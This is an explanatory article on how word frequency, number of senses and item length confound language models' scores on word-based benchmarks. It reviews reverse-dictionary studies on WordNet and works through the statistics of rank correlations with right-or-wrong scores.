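# Word frequency, number of senses and item length as confounds in language models' benchmark accuracy

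## What is a confound in a benchmark built from words?

A confound in a language model benchmark is a property of the test questions that varies along with the ability being tested and could produce the score in its place. Tests built around single words have several possible confounds, because some words are far more common than others, some have many meanings while most have one, and questions can range from three words to thirty. A model's accuracy can vary with all of these, so anyone using the score to measure what the model understands needs to know how much of it comes from the choice of words.

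A language model is a program that gives a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Its developers train it on a pretraining corpus, a very large collection of web pages, books and other writing. The model predicts each token in the corpus from the ones before it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. How well the model handles a word such as *porcupine* depends heavily on the passages in its corpus that mention the word or the animal. The number of such passages is the model's exposure to the word.

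A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, or items, and the tester marks the model's answer to each one right or wrong. Accuracy is the share of items the model gets right, so 720 right answers out of 1,000 is 72%. Every item counts equally, so whoever picks the items also decides how much weight rare words have in the result.

### What the items look like

Each item in a lexical benchmark tests a single word or a small contrast between words. In the reverse dictionary task, for example, the model reads a description and has to produce the word. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, give the description "A domesticated descendant of the wolf", to which the answer is *dog*. They also ran the task over the whole WordNet dictionary and found small positive correlations between accuracy and word frequency, number of senses and description length. Xia, Zhang and colleagues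 (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, include harder words, such as *unilateralism*, whose definition describes the belief that countries should run their foreign relations without consulting anyone else. Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, answered *isolationism* in all 21 attempts.

In word sense disambiguation, the model gets a sentence containing a word and picks the meaning that fits from a list, for example whether *bank* is a riverside or an institution. The best models now do this very well. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) measured a top score of 95.6% on a test set whose answer key lexicographers had corrected.

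A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one respect, one acceptable and one not. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, give *Victoria finds this book* against *Victoria finds these book*. In the standard version of this test the model writes nothing. The tester reads off the probability that the model gives to each token in turn, takes the logarithms and adds them:

log-probability of a sentence = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2, given token 1) + log p(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) + …

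Each term is zero or below, so a total closer to zero means a more probable sentence. The model gets an item right when it gives the acceptable sentence the higher total. Random guessing would get half the pairs right but would almost never produce a missing word, so accuracy figures from the two kinds of test are not directly comparable.

### WordNet

Many of these tests draw their material from WordNet, an electronic dictionary of English that the psychologist George Miller and colleagues at Princeton designed for programs to use. Miller (1995) defines a word as a form, which is a string of letters, paired with a sense. A form with more than one sense is polysemous. WordNet groups forms that share a sense into a set of synonyms called a synset, and most synsets have a short definition.

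The noun *leaf*, for example, has three senses because it belongs to three synsets: *leaf, leafage, foliage* (the organ of a plant), *leaf, folio* (a sheet of paper) and *leaf* alone (the hinged flap of a table). The botanical definition has three right answers, so a tester who used it as a reverse-dictionary item and accepted only *leaf* would mark *foliage* wrong.

Because forms and senses overlap like this, "the number of words in WordNet" could mean any of three counts. Most recent English studies of word sense disambiguation use version 3.0, from 2006, according to *The BD-LSC Dataset* (2026). For that version, openSUSE's *wnstats* manual page lists 117,659 synsets, 147,278 distinct strings and 206,941 word-sense pairs.

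The same page gives the number of senses by part of speech, counting *back* the noun and *back* the verb as separate entries. The distribution is very skewed, with only about 17% of entries having more than one sense. The average noun has 1.24 senses and the average verb 2.17.

The number of senses a word has also depends on how finely lexicographers divide its meanings. When Philippov and colleagues asked three professional lexicographers to choose senses for a set of difficult items, their agreement was 0.537, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. A word with eight WordNet senses might have four in a coarser dictionary, with no change in how people use it. Editions of the same database also differ. Open English Wordnet, which continues the Princeton database and released an edition as recently as December 2025, has now moved its proper nouns into a separate resource.

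### Frequency, senses and length

Word frequency is how often a word occurs in a specified corpus. Zipf's law, named after the American linguist George Kingsley Zipf, states that a word's frequency is roughly a constant divided by its rank, counting from the most common word. The second word occurs about half as often as the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. A few words therefore make up much of any text, and most of the vocabulary hardly appears. Van Heuven, Mandera and colleagues (2014) report that about 80% of the different words in *SUBTLEX-UK*, a frequency list from 201 million words of BBC subtitles, occur less than once per million words.

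Someone building a test will therefore get mostly rare words by picking at random from a frequency list like that one, and mostly common words by picking at random from running text.

Van Heuven's group also introduced the scale on which researchers now commonly report frequency. The Zipf value of a word is the base-10 logarithm of its occurrences per billion words, so one point up means ten times as common. Take a word that occurs 40 times in a corpus of 20 million words. That is 2 per million, or 2,000 per billion, and the logarithm of 2,000 is about 3.3. Going the other way, a Zipf value of 4.26 means 10 to the power 4.26, which is about 18,200 per billion or 18 per million. The group's own examples give a feeling for the range:

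| Zipf value | Occurrences per million words | Examples in British subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | harelip, proofread |
| 2 | 0.1 | doorkeeper, sunshade |
| 3 | 1 | beanstalk, dumpling |
| 4 | 10 | dirt, muffin |
| 5 | 100 | bedroom, drive |
| 6 | 1,000 | day, work |
| 7 | 10,000 | the, and |

On the Zipf scale, values of 3 and below count as low frequency and values of 4 and above as high. Because zero has no logarithm, the conversion adds one to every count and slightly corrects the corpus size. A word that never occurs in the full subtitle corpus gets 0.70. In the much smaller corpus from CBeebies, a channel for preschool children, an unseen word gets 2.23, which is higher than the value for *doorkeeper* in the table. A Zipf value therefore depends on the corpus it comes from, even though the scale is the same.

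Researchers also have to decide what counts as the same word. White and Arase give *walks* and *walked* separate frequencies. For *MORFES*, a test of Modern Greek word endings, Perros, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2026) add up the frequencies of several forms of each verb, because a Greek verb's dictionary form is often rare even when the verb is common.

The usual measure of a word's number of senses is its sense count in WordNet. *Towards Automated Lexicography* (2026) notes that common words tend to have more senses, so this count is not independent of frequency.

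Item length can refer to several quantities. In the reverse dictionary task, it usually means the number of words in the description. The answer also has a length, in letters or in tokens, and rare words tend to break into more tokens. For a minimal pair, the relevant length is that of the sentence. Each extra token adds a log-probability of zero or less to the sentence's total, so a long sentence tends to have a lower log-probability than a short one even if both are ordinary. White and Arase divide by the number of words when they compare how expected different sentences are. The whole prompt, including its instructions and worked examples, has a length too. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of an experiment on cultural differences in which one condition also has a longer prompt, so any difference in the output might come from the extra words.

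### One model, two lists

A hypothetical model correctly names 80% of common words from their definitions and 40% of rare ones. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72% on a list of 80% common and 20% rare words, and 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48% on a list with those proportions reversed. The two scores differ by 24 points even though the model is the same.

Real word lists differ by this much and more. BLiMP, the standard English collection of minimal pairs, mostly uses common words. White and Arase put its median Zipf value at 4.26. The rarest of the three versions they generated from the same sentence patterns has a median of 1.85, so its typical word is over 200 times less common. Filtering also changes the mix of words. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) started with 97,707 Wikipedia pages and ended with 222 Dutch word puzzles after removing, among many other things, clues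 they judged too obscure for a human player. Xia and colleagues report that six models persistently failed to name 15–29% of their English words and 57–72% of their Chinese words. The Chinese set was harder by design, so the gap does not measure how much worse the models' Chinese is.

### Confound, difficulty or proxy

Whether the 24 points in the invented example are a defect depends on what the tester wants to conclude. Social scientists call an ability such as "understanding concepts" a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes as a quantity that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines a test as having construct validity if it measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. If the tester claims that a model can work out a concept from a description, frequency is a confound, because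 the claim is not about how common the concept's name is.

Word frequency could confound the Greek test, which Perros and colleagues use to find out whether a model can apply the rules of Greek inflection. With a common word, the model might simply reproduce a form that appeared thousands of times in its training text. They therefore prefer words with a Zipf value of 3 or below, and only 8 of their 500 words reach 4, mostly irregular verbs such as those for "be" and "have". This makes recall a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since even a rare form may have appeared in the training text.

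When a test is meant to measure the size of a model's vocabulary, word frequency is a real source of difficulty and part of what is being tested. Failures on rare words are then the finding, and a word list that left them out would be faulty. The number of senses can also be part of what a test measures. In word sense disambiguation, the task is to choose among a word's senses, so a guesser has a one-in-two chance on a word with two senses and a one-in-ten chance on a word with ten. The Dutch puzzles depend on polysemy even more directly, because the solver must find the one word that fits three clues, such as *advocaat* for a lawyer, an egg liqueur and the football coach Dick Advocaat.

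A property can also serve as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something the researcher cannot observe. A model's exposure to the word *dumpling* could affect its accuracy, but for most models outsiders cannot count that exposure. The word's frequency in BBC subtitles can serve as a proxy for it, even though that frequency has no effect on a model that never saw the subtitles. Xu and colleagues use general word frequencies from sources such as Wikipedia and books because they cannot count exposure directly. Calling a property a proxy does not settle whether the hidden quantity, here exposure, is a confound or a real source of difficulty.

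A single wrong answer seldom shows which of these caused it. The model that kept answering *isolationism* picked *unilateralism* from four options in every ordering, and it gave the right answer in all 20 samples when Xia and colleagues added that the word began with *u*, so the word had evidently appeared in its training data. They list other reasons an item can fail, including a definition that fits several words equally well. In their multiple-choice test, one wrong option is a random word of similar frequency and length to the right answer, so a model cannot choose between those two by familiarity or length alone.

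### Comparing items and comparing models

These comparisons are between items within one model. The training text is the same for every item, so if the model does worse on rare words, the cause must be in the items or in how the model learned those words. But the items differ in many ways at once. Rare words may have fewer senses, longer spellings and vaguer definitions, so a correlation with frequency would partly reflect those differences too.

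Comparisons between models are safer in one way, because two models that take the same test face the same mix of words. But the mix can still determine which model scores higher. For example, a second imaginary model might name 70% of common words and 60% of rare ones. It would trail the first model by 68% to 72% on the list with mostly common words, but lead by 62% to 48% on the list with mostly rare words. A reader couldn't tell from either pair of totals that the ranking depends on the list, but separate accuracy figures for common and rare words would show it.

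## What did the WordNet reverse-dictionary test find?

Xu and colleagues gave six open language models the definitions in WordNet and asked for the matching words. The models got between 12.8% and 40.8% of them right. They did slightly better when the word was more common, had more senses or had a longer definition. The average rank correlations were only 0.14, 0.08 and 0.12, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings agree completely. The best of the six, Llama 2 13B, came out in 2023, and newer models do much better.

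### How the test worked

The WordNet run extended a larger experiment with 15 open models from the Falcon, LLaMA, Mistral, MPT, Phi and Pythia families. These models continue whatever text they receive, so Xu and colleagues set up the task as a pattern. Each example in the prompt consisted of a description, an arrow and the right word. For "a small very thin pancake", the word would be *crepe*. The prompt ended with a description and an arrow, and the model had to supply the word.

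The models used greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token, so the same prompt always gave the same answer. The researchers cut off the output at the end of the line. An answer was right only if it exactly matched the expected word or one of its listed synonyms, so a model that answered *hedgehog* got no credit when the expected word was *porcupine*.

Most of the items came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 concrete objects that people can easily name. The prompts contained from 1 to 48 examples. Three examples improved accuracy a lot, and it levelled off somewhere between 12 and 24. With 24 examples, accuracy ranged from 46.5% for Pythia 1.4B to 78.3% for Llama 2 13B, and larger models generally did better.

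Accuracy depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. When the prompt had none, just the words "can be called as" after the description, average accuracy on the same objects fell from about 65% to 40%. When the examples paired descriptions with the wrong words, Llama 2 13B dropped to 0.1%, while Pythia 6.9B still got 47.0%. Llama 2 13B apparently followed the examples even when they made no sense, so a score can depend on the tester's choice of examples as well as test words.

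### Results over the whole of WordNet

For the WordNet run, Xu and colleagues again put 24 examples in the prompt, all from THINGS. They took each word's number of senses from WordNet, counted the words in its definition, and took its frequency from *wordfreq*, a general compilation. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between each property and whether the model got the item right.

| Model | ρ with description length | ρ with number of senses | ρ with word frequency | Accuracy |
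|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.088 | 0.068 | 0.148 | 12.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.138 | 0.061 | 0.136 | 21.7% |
| Falcon-RW 7B | 0.114 | 0.070 | 0.131 | 28.6% |
| Falcon 7B | 0.116 | 0.098 | 0.144 | 31.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.144 | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.137 | 0.069 | 0.121 | 40.8% |
| Average | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 28.4% |

All 18 correlations are positive, and they barely change from model to model, even though accuracy more than triples from the top of the table to the bottom. Six models are too few to show that the frequency effect shrinks as models improve. The best model has the lowest correlation with frequency and the worst has the highest, but the four in between don't follow that pattern.

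Xu and colleagues call the overall influence of the three properties "moderate". By the usual rules of thumb it is weak, since "moderate" starts at around 0.3. However, marking each answer only as right or wrong limits how high ρ can go.

The models had trouble with rare words and also with the most common ones, such as *be*, *have*, *do*, *make*, *take* and *use*, so performance did not rise steadily with frequency either. The positive correlation (ρ = 0.14) does not reveal the difficulty with the most common words.

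### Everyday objects and the whole dictionary

Llama 2 13B named 78.3% of the objects in THINGS but only 40.8% of the items in WordNet. The other five models also scored lower on WordNet, by between 34 and 41 percentage points. Llama 2 13B did worse on WordNet than Pythia 1.4B, a model about a ninth its size, did on THINGS. Comparing those two scores without knowing which items were tested would wrongly rank Pythia 1.4B above Llama 2 13B.

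This drop is much larger than one might expect from the weak correlations, probably because THINGS differs from the rest of WordNet in many ways at once. Its words are the names of everyday objects, while WordNet also has abstract nouns, names of people and places, and specialist terms that few English speakers know. About 30% of WordNet's synsets are verbs, adjectives and adverbs, according to the counts on its *wnstats* manual page.

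The prompt also suited the concrete-object set better, because its 24 examples were concrete objects in both runs. The other set included verbs and adverbs, and a model that follows its examples closely might answer with a noun when the correct answer is a verb. Xu and colleagues left the influence of the examples for later work, so it is unclear how much this lowered the score on that set.

The style of WordNet's definitions is a less likely cause. Of the 1,854 objects in THINGS, 1,797 have a WordNet entry. When the researchers reran the test on those objects with WordNet's definitions in place of the originals, accuracy dropped only a little. This suggests the models can handle WordNet's style, at least for objects, so most of the loss must come from something else.

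A third set of items comes from *Learning to Understand Phrases by Embedding the Dictionary* (Hill, Cho and colleagues, 2015), which asked ten native English speakers to describe 200 nouns, verbs and adjectives in a sentence each. One described *prefer* as "when you like one thing more than another thing". Two other people then listed up to three words that fitted each description, and the writer had to try again if the intended word did not come up. Llama 2 13B got 73.6% of these items right, nearly as many as on THINGS, although the set had no list of accepted synonyms. Including verbs and adjectives is therefore not enough to explain a score of 40.8%.

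But Hill and colleagues had made their set easier in two other ways. They drew the words from the 3,000 most frequent in the British National Corpus, a large sample of British English, and left out the top 100. This excluded the rare and very common words that gave the models trouble in WordNet. They also had other people check the descriptions, and removed those too vague to identify the word. Nobody had checked WordNet's definitions like that. Either choice, or both, could explain the high score.

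### What counted as a word

Xu and colleagues report testing "117,659 words". WordNet 3.0 has exactly that many synsets, so the items were almost certainly synsets, each of which can contain several words. The totals on the *wnstats* page give an average of about 1.8 words per synset.

This makes it unclear what the frequency correlation measures. For example, the synset that contains *leaf*, *leafage* and *foliage* has both a common word (*leaf*) and a very rare one (*leafage*). The researchers don't specify whether they used the frequency of the first word listed, the most common word, the average across the synset, or the word the model produced. If they used *leafage*, this item would count as a rare word even if the model had correctly answered *leaf*. Number of senses has the same problem, because *leaf* has three senses and the other words in the synset may have fewer.

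Such mix-ups would normally add noise and pull the correlations towards zero, so the true correlations could be somewhat stronger than those in the table. But a consistent rule, such as always taking the most common word, could shift the correlations in either direction.

The scoring is also less clear than in the main experiment. Synonyms counted as correct with THINGS, but the accuracy column for the WordNet run is labelled only "exact match". If synonyms such as *foliage* counted, synsets with many words were easier because they had more correct answers. If they didn't, those synsets were harder because a model could understand the definition and still pick the wrong synonym. The number of synonyms could affect accuracy either way, and the analysis does not include it.

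Finally, a list of synsets contains many words more than once. A verb with ten senses belongs to ten synsets, so it can appear as ten items, each with its own definition. All ten have the same frequency, because *wordfreq* counts strings, not meanings. The few WordNet entries with more than one sense make up 38% of its word-sense pairs. Many test items therefore define an uncommon meaning of a common word but still count as high-frequency.

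### An earlier analysis of older systems

Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-channel Reverse Dictionary Model*, had already found the same trouble at both ends of the frequency range in systems that researchers built for the reverse dictionary task before large language models took over. These systems convert a description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for words whose vectors match it. Zhang and colleagues added other clues to their system, such as the parts that make up a word and the category it belongs to.

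The test used 38,113 words with 80,658 WordNet definitions, about two per word. It was more lenient than the 2024 test because the right word only had to be among a system's first ten suggestions. The word-definition pairs were also in the training data, so a system could partly rely on having seen them before.

Accuracy fell as the number of senses went up, which is the opposite direction from the small positive correlations in the 2024 table. The size of the fall depended on the system, and Zhang and colleagues report that their own hardly got worse even on the words with the most senses. Accuracy was lowest for the most common and the least common words. They divided the words into six bands by frequency rank and worked out the average number of senses in each:

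| Frequency band | Number of words | Average number of senses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most common) | 3,299 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 3,243 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3,515 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 3,300 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5,565 | 1.7 |
| 6 (least common) | 19,191 | 1.4 |

In the table, the most common words have four times as many senses as the least common. They make up only 9% of the words in the test, but with an average of 5.6 senses each, they account for roughly 23% of the definitions. They therefore lower the total much more if the tester counts definitions instead of words.

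The systems also did very badly when the description was a single word. Only 672 of the 80,658 descriptions (less than 1%) were that short, so they hardly affect the overall score. They could matter more in a test built from, say, a dictionary that often defines words with a synonym.

### Explanations that neither paper tested

Both papers offer similar reasons for these patterns. Zhang and colleagues attribute the trouble with rare words to poor vectors, since a system learns a word's vector from the passages that contain it, and few passages contain a rare word. Xu and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models have difficulty learning rare words.

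Both papers attribute models' difficulty with the most common words to the number of senses those words have. Xu and colleagues add that words like *have* and *make* may be hard to describe precisely. This is a slightly different explanation, because a word with only one sense could still be hard to define.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a longer description gives the model more information, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a single word gives it too little.

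Neither paper tested any of this, though all of it is plausible. Zhang and colleagues write that the high average of 5.6 senses "explains" the poor results in the top band. They show that the top band has more senses and lower accuracy, but it also differs from the other bands in other ways. A direct check would compare words with the same number of senses across the bands. If accuracy on common words with one sense matched accuracy in the middle bands, the explanation would hold up. If it were still low, something else about common words would have to be responsible.

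Comparing models' accuracy on short and long descriptions of the same word could test the explanation for length. Without that test, the correlation between length and accuracy might only mean that lexicographers write longer definitions for the kinds of words that are easier for models. For example, the definition of an animal may describe its size, colour and habitat, while the definition of an adverb may just be "in a careful manner".

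Two examples from Zhang and colleagues show that individual items can go against the general pattern. Their system found the unusual word *postnuptial* from the definition "relating to events after a marriage", because *post* matches "after" and the rest of the definition points to marriage. It failed on the familiar word *takeaway* because the definition, "concession made by a labor union to a company", gave a sense few people would think of.

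### Results for later models

Accuracy rose quickly after 2023. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, repeated the THINGS test with 67 open models. The main one, Llama 3 70B, got 89.5% of the objects right with 24 examples, 11 points more than Llama 2 13B. With one example it got 79.5%, still above Llama 2 13B's score with 24.

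The researchers also checked how much the wording mattered. Llama 3 70B's accuracy was 83.0% when GPT-3.5 rewrote the descriptions of the objects, and still 77.5% when the researchers shuffled the words of the original descriptions. Much of the information that identifies an object is evidently in the words themselves, whatever their order. This fits the idea that longer descriptions help by providing more clues, though these experiments did not test length.

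Llama 3 70B reached 71.6% on 21,402 concepts from WordNet. That is 31 points above the 40.8% from 2024, but the gain can't all be credited to the newer model because the test had changed. The newer set contained only words for which psychologists had published ratings of how concrete they are and at what age people learn them. These ratings cover tens of thousands of words, most of them generally known, so the selection removes much of WordNet's obscure vocabulary. The examples in the prompt, previously taken only from a list of objects, now also came from WordNet. Both changes should make the test easier. The gap between objects and the wider vocabulary shrank from 37 points to 18, and some of that must also be due to the new selection.

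The 200 descriptions by Hill and colleagues allow a fairer comparison over time, because the items have stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 system gave the right word as its first answer for 32% of them. A 2020 system based on RoBERTa, an earlier language model, managed 43%, and Llama 2 13B got 73.6%. Almeman and Espinosa-Anke (2024), in *GEAR*, reached 89% to 93%, depending on the prompt. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, for a list of candidate words, averaged the vectors of those words and chose the dictionary entry closest to the average. Choosing from a list of entries gave them an advantage over Llama 2 13B, which had to produce the exact word without one.

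The same method got 65–70% on 500 definitions from WordNet. Almeman and Espinosa-Anke describe this set as "unseen", but that was certain only for the older systems, whose builders had kept the words out of the training data. WordNet has been freely available online for decades, so GPT-4o-mini's training data may well have included the definitions.

By the end of 2025, published accuracy was around 90% for everyday objects and common words and around 70% for a broader English vocabulary. Xia and colleagues reported similar results in 2026, when six models persistently failed on 15–29% of English words. None of these studies repeated the test on all of WordNet, so no newer figure is directly comparable to the 40.8%, but current frontier models would probably score well above it.

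High accuracy in English does not carry over to words that rarely appear in models' training data. In *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026) digitised a 1966 dictionary of the dialect of Mainz, a city in western Germany. They gave twelve open models each word's meaning in Standard German and asked for the dialect word, such as *Schimmes* for hunger. The best model, GPT-OSS 120B, got 1.51% right, and the average was 0.56%.

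They also reversed the task and asked the models to define the words. Llama 3.3 70B correctly defined 91.7% of the words in an English comparison set but only 6.3% of the dialect words. The obvious explanation is low exposure, because the dialect is mostly spoken and models have little text to learn it from. The dictionary's age may add to the difficulty, since the dialect has been losing its distinctive words for decades and some entries may now be unfamiliar even in Mainz.

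## Why are rank correlations used, and what do they hide?

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how closely the ranking of items by one property matches their ranking by another. It suits word frequency because frequencies differ by factors of up to a million, and because researchers don't know in advance what kind of curve relates frequency to accuracy. But ρ also depends on a model's overall accuracy and on whether researchers correlate single items or averages over groups of items, so values from different models or tests are hard to compare.

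### Calculating ρ by hand

The frequencies of the six words below are approximate and come from British subtitles. The scores are hypothetical results for a model that tries to name each word 20 times.

| Word | Occurrences per million | Right answers out of 20 | Frequency rank | Score rank | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| harelip | 0.01 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| doorkeeper | 0.1 | 9 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
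| dumpling | 1 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| muffin | 10 | 15 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| bedroom | 100 | 18 | 5 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| day | 1,000 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The last column adds up to 8. For n items without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

which gives 1 − 48/210 = 0.77. Two identical orders would give 1, and two opposite orders −1.

This shortcut fails when items tie. The general method gives tied items the average of the ranks they span, then calculates the ordinary correlation coefficient, Pearson's r, on the ranks. Pearson's r measures how close points lie to a straight line.

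Pearson's r for these six words is only 0.18 on the original frequencies. *Day* is so much more common than the other five words that they are bunched together near zero, and r depends mostly on *day*, where the model did only moderately well. Taking logarithms of the frequencies raises r to 0.77. Spearman's ρ is 0.77 either way, because it depends only on the order of the words, which logarithms don't change. It would still be 0.77 if *day* were five times as common. ρ is therefore the same for raw counts, occurrences per million and Zipf values.

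The choice matters just as much with real vocabularies. Casas, Hernández-Fernández and colleagues (2019), in *Polysemy and Brevity versus Frequency in Language*, compared how often 16,286 English words occur in Wikipedia with how many senses they have in WordNet. Pearson's r was 0.068 and ρ was 0.422. For 5,289 Dutch words, r was 0.008, which is indistinguishable from zero, and ρ was 0.395. The researchers preferred correlations to fitting an equation because linguists are still revising the equations for such relations. (Separating the effects of two such related properties on accuracy takes a partial correlation, which holds one of them constant.)

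Some researchers instead report Kendall's tau, which is based on pairs of items. The six words form 15 pairs. The more common word has the higher score in 12 pairs and the lower score in the other 3, so tau is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. Tau is easier to put into words than ρ, but it is usually smaller. In Casas and colleagues' English data, tau was 0.307 and ρ was 0.422, so a tau from one paper should not be compared directly with a ρ from another.

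Ranks also discard how far apart words are in frequency. In a test made up of the whole British subtitle list, about four-fifths of the ranks would only separate rare words from even rarer ones, and ρ would reflect little of the difference between *dumpling* and *day*.

### When each answer is only right or wrong

In the six-word example, the scores ran from 4 to 18. In most benchmarks, though, each item has a single score of 1 or 0, so all the right answers tie, and so do all the wrong ones. A ranking by frequency can't match a ranking with only two places, so ρ can't reach 1 however strong the relation is.

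The limit can be worked out for a test with n items, of which the model gets a share p right, assuming that no two words have the same frequency. If the words are ranked from 1 (rarest) to n, ρ is the Pearson correlation between a word's rank and its score (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations.

- The standard deviation of the scores is √(p(1 − p)), and that of the ranks is very nearly n/√12.
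- The covariance is p(1 − p) × D, where D is the average rank of the right items minus the average rank of the wrong ones.
- D equals n × (A − ½), where A is the chance that a randomly chosen right item is more common than a randomly chosen wrong one.

The last step follows from counting. An item's rank is one more than the number of items below it. Below an average right item are a share A of the wrong items and half of the other right items. Below an average wrong item are a share 1 − A of the right items and half of the other wrong ones. Subtracting the second count from the first leaves n × (A − ½). Putting the three parts together gives

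ρ = √(3p(1 − p)) × (2A − 1)

The second factor describes the relation between frequency and success. It is 0 when right and wrong items are equally common overall, and 1 when every right item is more common than every wrong one. *Rank-Biserial Correlation* (Cureton, 1956) introduced a coefficient with fixed limits of −1 and 1 for this case, where a ranking is compared with a two-way split.

The first factor depends only on accuracy and sets the maximum possible ρ. This limit is highest, at 0.87, when accuracy is 50%, and it falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%, so it matters more as models improve. Philippov and colleagues measured 95.6% accuracy for the best model in word sense disambiguation. At that accuracy, ρ could not exceed 0.36 even if every failure were on a rarer word than every success.

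### The WordNet results, rescaled

The six models in the WordNet test differ in accuracy, so their ceilings differ too. Dividing each ρ by its ceiling gives 2A − 1, which is the "rescaled" figure in this table.

| Model | Accuracy | Highest possible ρ | Frequency: ρ | Frequency: rescaled | Description length: ρ | Description length: rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 12.8% | 0.58 | 0.148 | 0.26 | 0.088 | 0.15 |
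| Pythia 6.9B | 21.7% | 0.71 | 0.136 | 0.19 | 0.138 | 0.19 |
| Falcon-RW 7B | 28.6% | 0.78 | 0.131 | 0.17 | 0.114 | 0.15 |
| Falcon 7B | 31.5% | 0.80 | 0.144 | 0.18 | 0.116 | 0.14 |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9% | 0.83 | 0.144 | 0.17 | 0.127 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.8% | 0.85 | 0.121 | 0.14 | 0.137 | 0.16 |

Rescaling changes the results for both properties. The raw correlation with frequency hardly differs between models, but the rescaled one falls from 0.26 for Pythia 1.4B to 0.14 for Llama 2 13B, and the four models in between now roughly follow the trend. If we pick one word that a model named and one that it missed, the named word is more common 63% of the time for Pythia 1.4B and 57% of the time for Llama 2 13B.

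The opposite is true of description length, where nearly all of the apparent difference between the weakest and strongest models comes from the ceiling. The raw correlations, 0.088 for the weakest model and 0.137 for the strongest, could suggest that better models make more use of long descriptions, but the rescaled correlations are 0.15 and 0.16.

Whether frequency matters less to better models depends on how its effect is measured. Suppose that accuracy rises in a straight line from the rarest word to the most common. The difference between the two ends is then ρ × √(12p(1 − p)). For Pythia 1.4B, accuracy would rise from about 4% to 21%, or 17 percentage points. For Llama 2 13B, it would rise from about 31% to 51%, or 21 points. From the weakest model to the strongest, the effect of frequency therefore grows in percentage points, but accuracy on the most common words falls from about five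 times that on the rarest to less than twice.

*When effect sizes disagree*, by McGrath and Meyer, compares the correlation coefficient with the standardised difference between two averages. The two measures respond differently to how evenly cases are split between the two values of a yes-or-no variable, so the choice between them can change a study's conclusions.

A third option is to assume that each answer depends on a hidden continuous quantity, such as how well the model knows the word, and is right when that quantity passes a threshold. *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant R^2 via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula* (Dey and Zipunnikov, 2019) shows how to estimate the correlation with the hidden quantity. (AUC, the "area under the curve", is another name for A.) Under this model, an A of 0.8 implies a hidden correlation of 0.6 if half the outcomes are positive, but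 only 0.4 if 1% are. Applied to the WordNet results, the method gives a correlation with frequency of roughly 0.24 for Pythia 1.4B and 0.16 for Llama 2 13B. The correlation still falls, but by less than the drop from 0.26 to 0.14.

The right measure depends on the question. Percentage points are needed to show how much a score would drop on a list of rarer words. A and the rescaled figure are better for measuring how well frequency separates a model's successes from its failures. The raw ρ is the least useful for comparing models, because it depends on the model's accuracy as well as the strength of the relation.

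### Ties in the other variable

The formula assumes that no two items tie on the property being correlated with accuracy. Ties do occur in description length, since thousands of definitions have the same number of words, and in frequency, since some words appear in several synsets. These ties have little effect unless a single value is very common. Even if a quarter of all items had the same frequency, the conversion between ρ and A would change by less than 1%.

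Casas and colleagues report that the median word in WordNet has one sense, so more than half of the vocabulary is tied on number of senses. The highest possible ρ for this variable therefore depends heavily on how many test items have only one sense. If the share were 83%, as it is for WordNet's entries, the ceiling would be roughly 0.5 for Llama 2 13B and 0.9 for Pythia 1.4B, the opposite order from the ceilings in the table. Llama 2 13B got 41% of the items right, but only 17% would have several senses, so most of its successes would have to be on single-sense words and would tie with its failures.

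If the share of single-sense items were 62%, as it is for word-sense pairs, the ceilings would be about 0.9 and 0.7 instead. It is unclear which word's senses Xu and colleagues counted for each synset, and therefore which pair of ceilings is closer to the true values, so the table omits the number of senses.

Statisticians have studied the same problem in data with many zeros, such as insurance claims. In *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data*, Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025) simulated pairs of strongly related counts in which about 83% of the values were zero. The average estimate of ρ was only 0.35, but the highest value possible for those data was 0.40. Their version of ρ treats ties differently from the usual one, so the 0.40 limit does not apply to WordNet. They recommend reporting the attainable limits along with the estimate, which would also help readers of benchmark papers.

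Switching to Kendall's tau does not avoid the problem. Casas and colleagues point out that the absolute value of tau, in its basic form, can't exceed one minus the share of pairs that tie. When every score is 1 or 0, at least half of all pairs tie, so this form of tau never exceeds 0.5. A common variant that adjusts for ties can reach at most 0.71 when the other variable has no ties.

### Relations that rise and then fall

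ρ measures a tendency to go up or down throughout the range. If accuracy first rises with frequency and then falls, the two parts cancel out. Suppose a test has five equally large bands of words, from the rarest to the most common, and a model's accuracy in them is 20%, 40%, 50%, 40% and 20%. Frequency clearly matters to this model, which does more than twice as well in the middle as at either end. But its right answers are on average exactly as common as its wrong ones, and ρ is 0.

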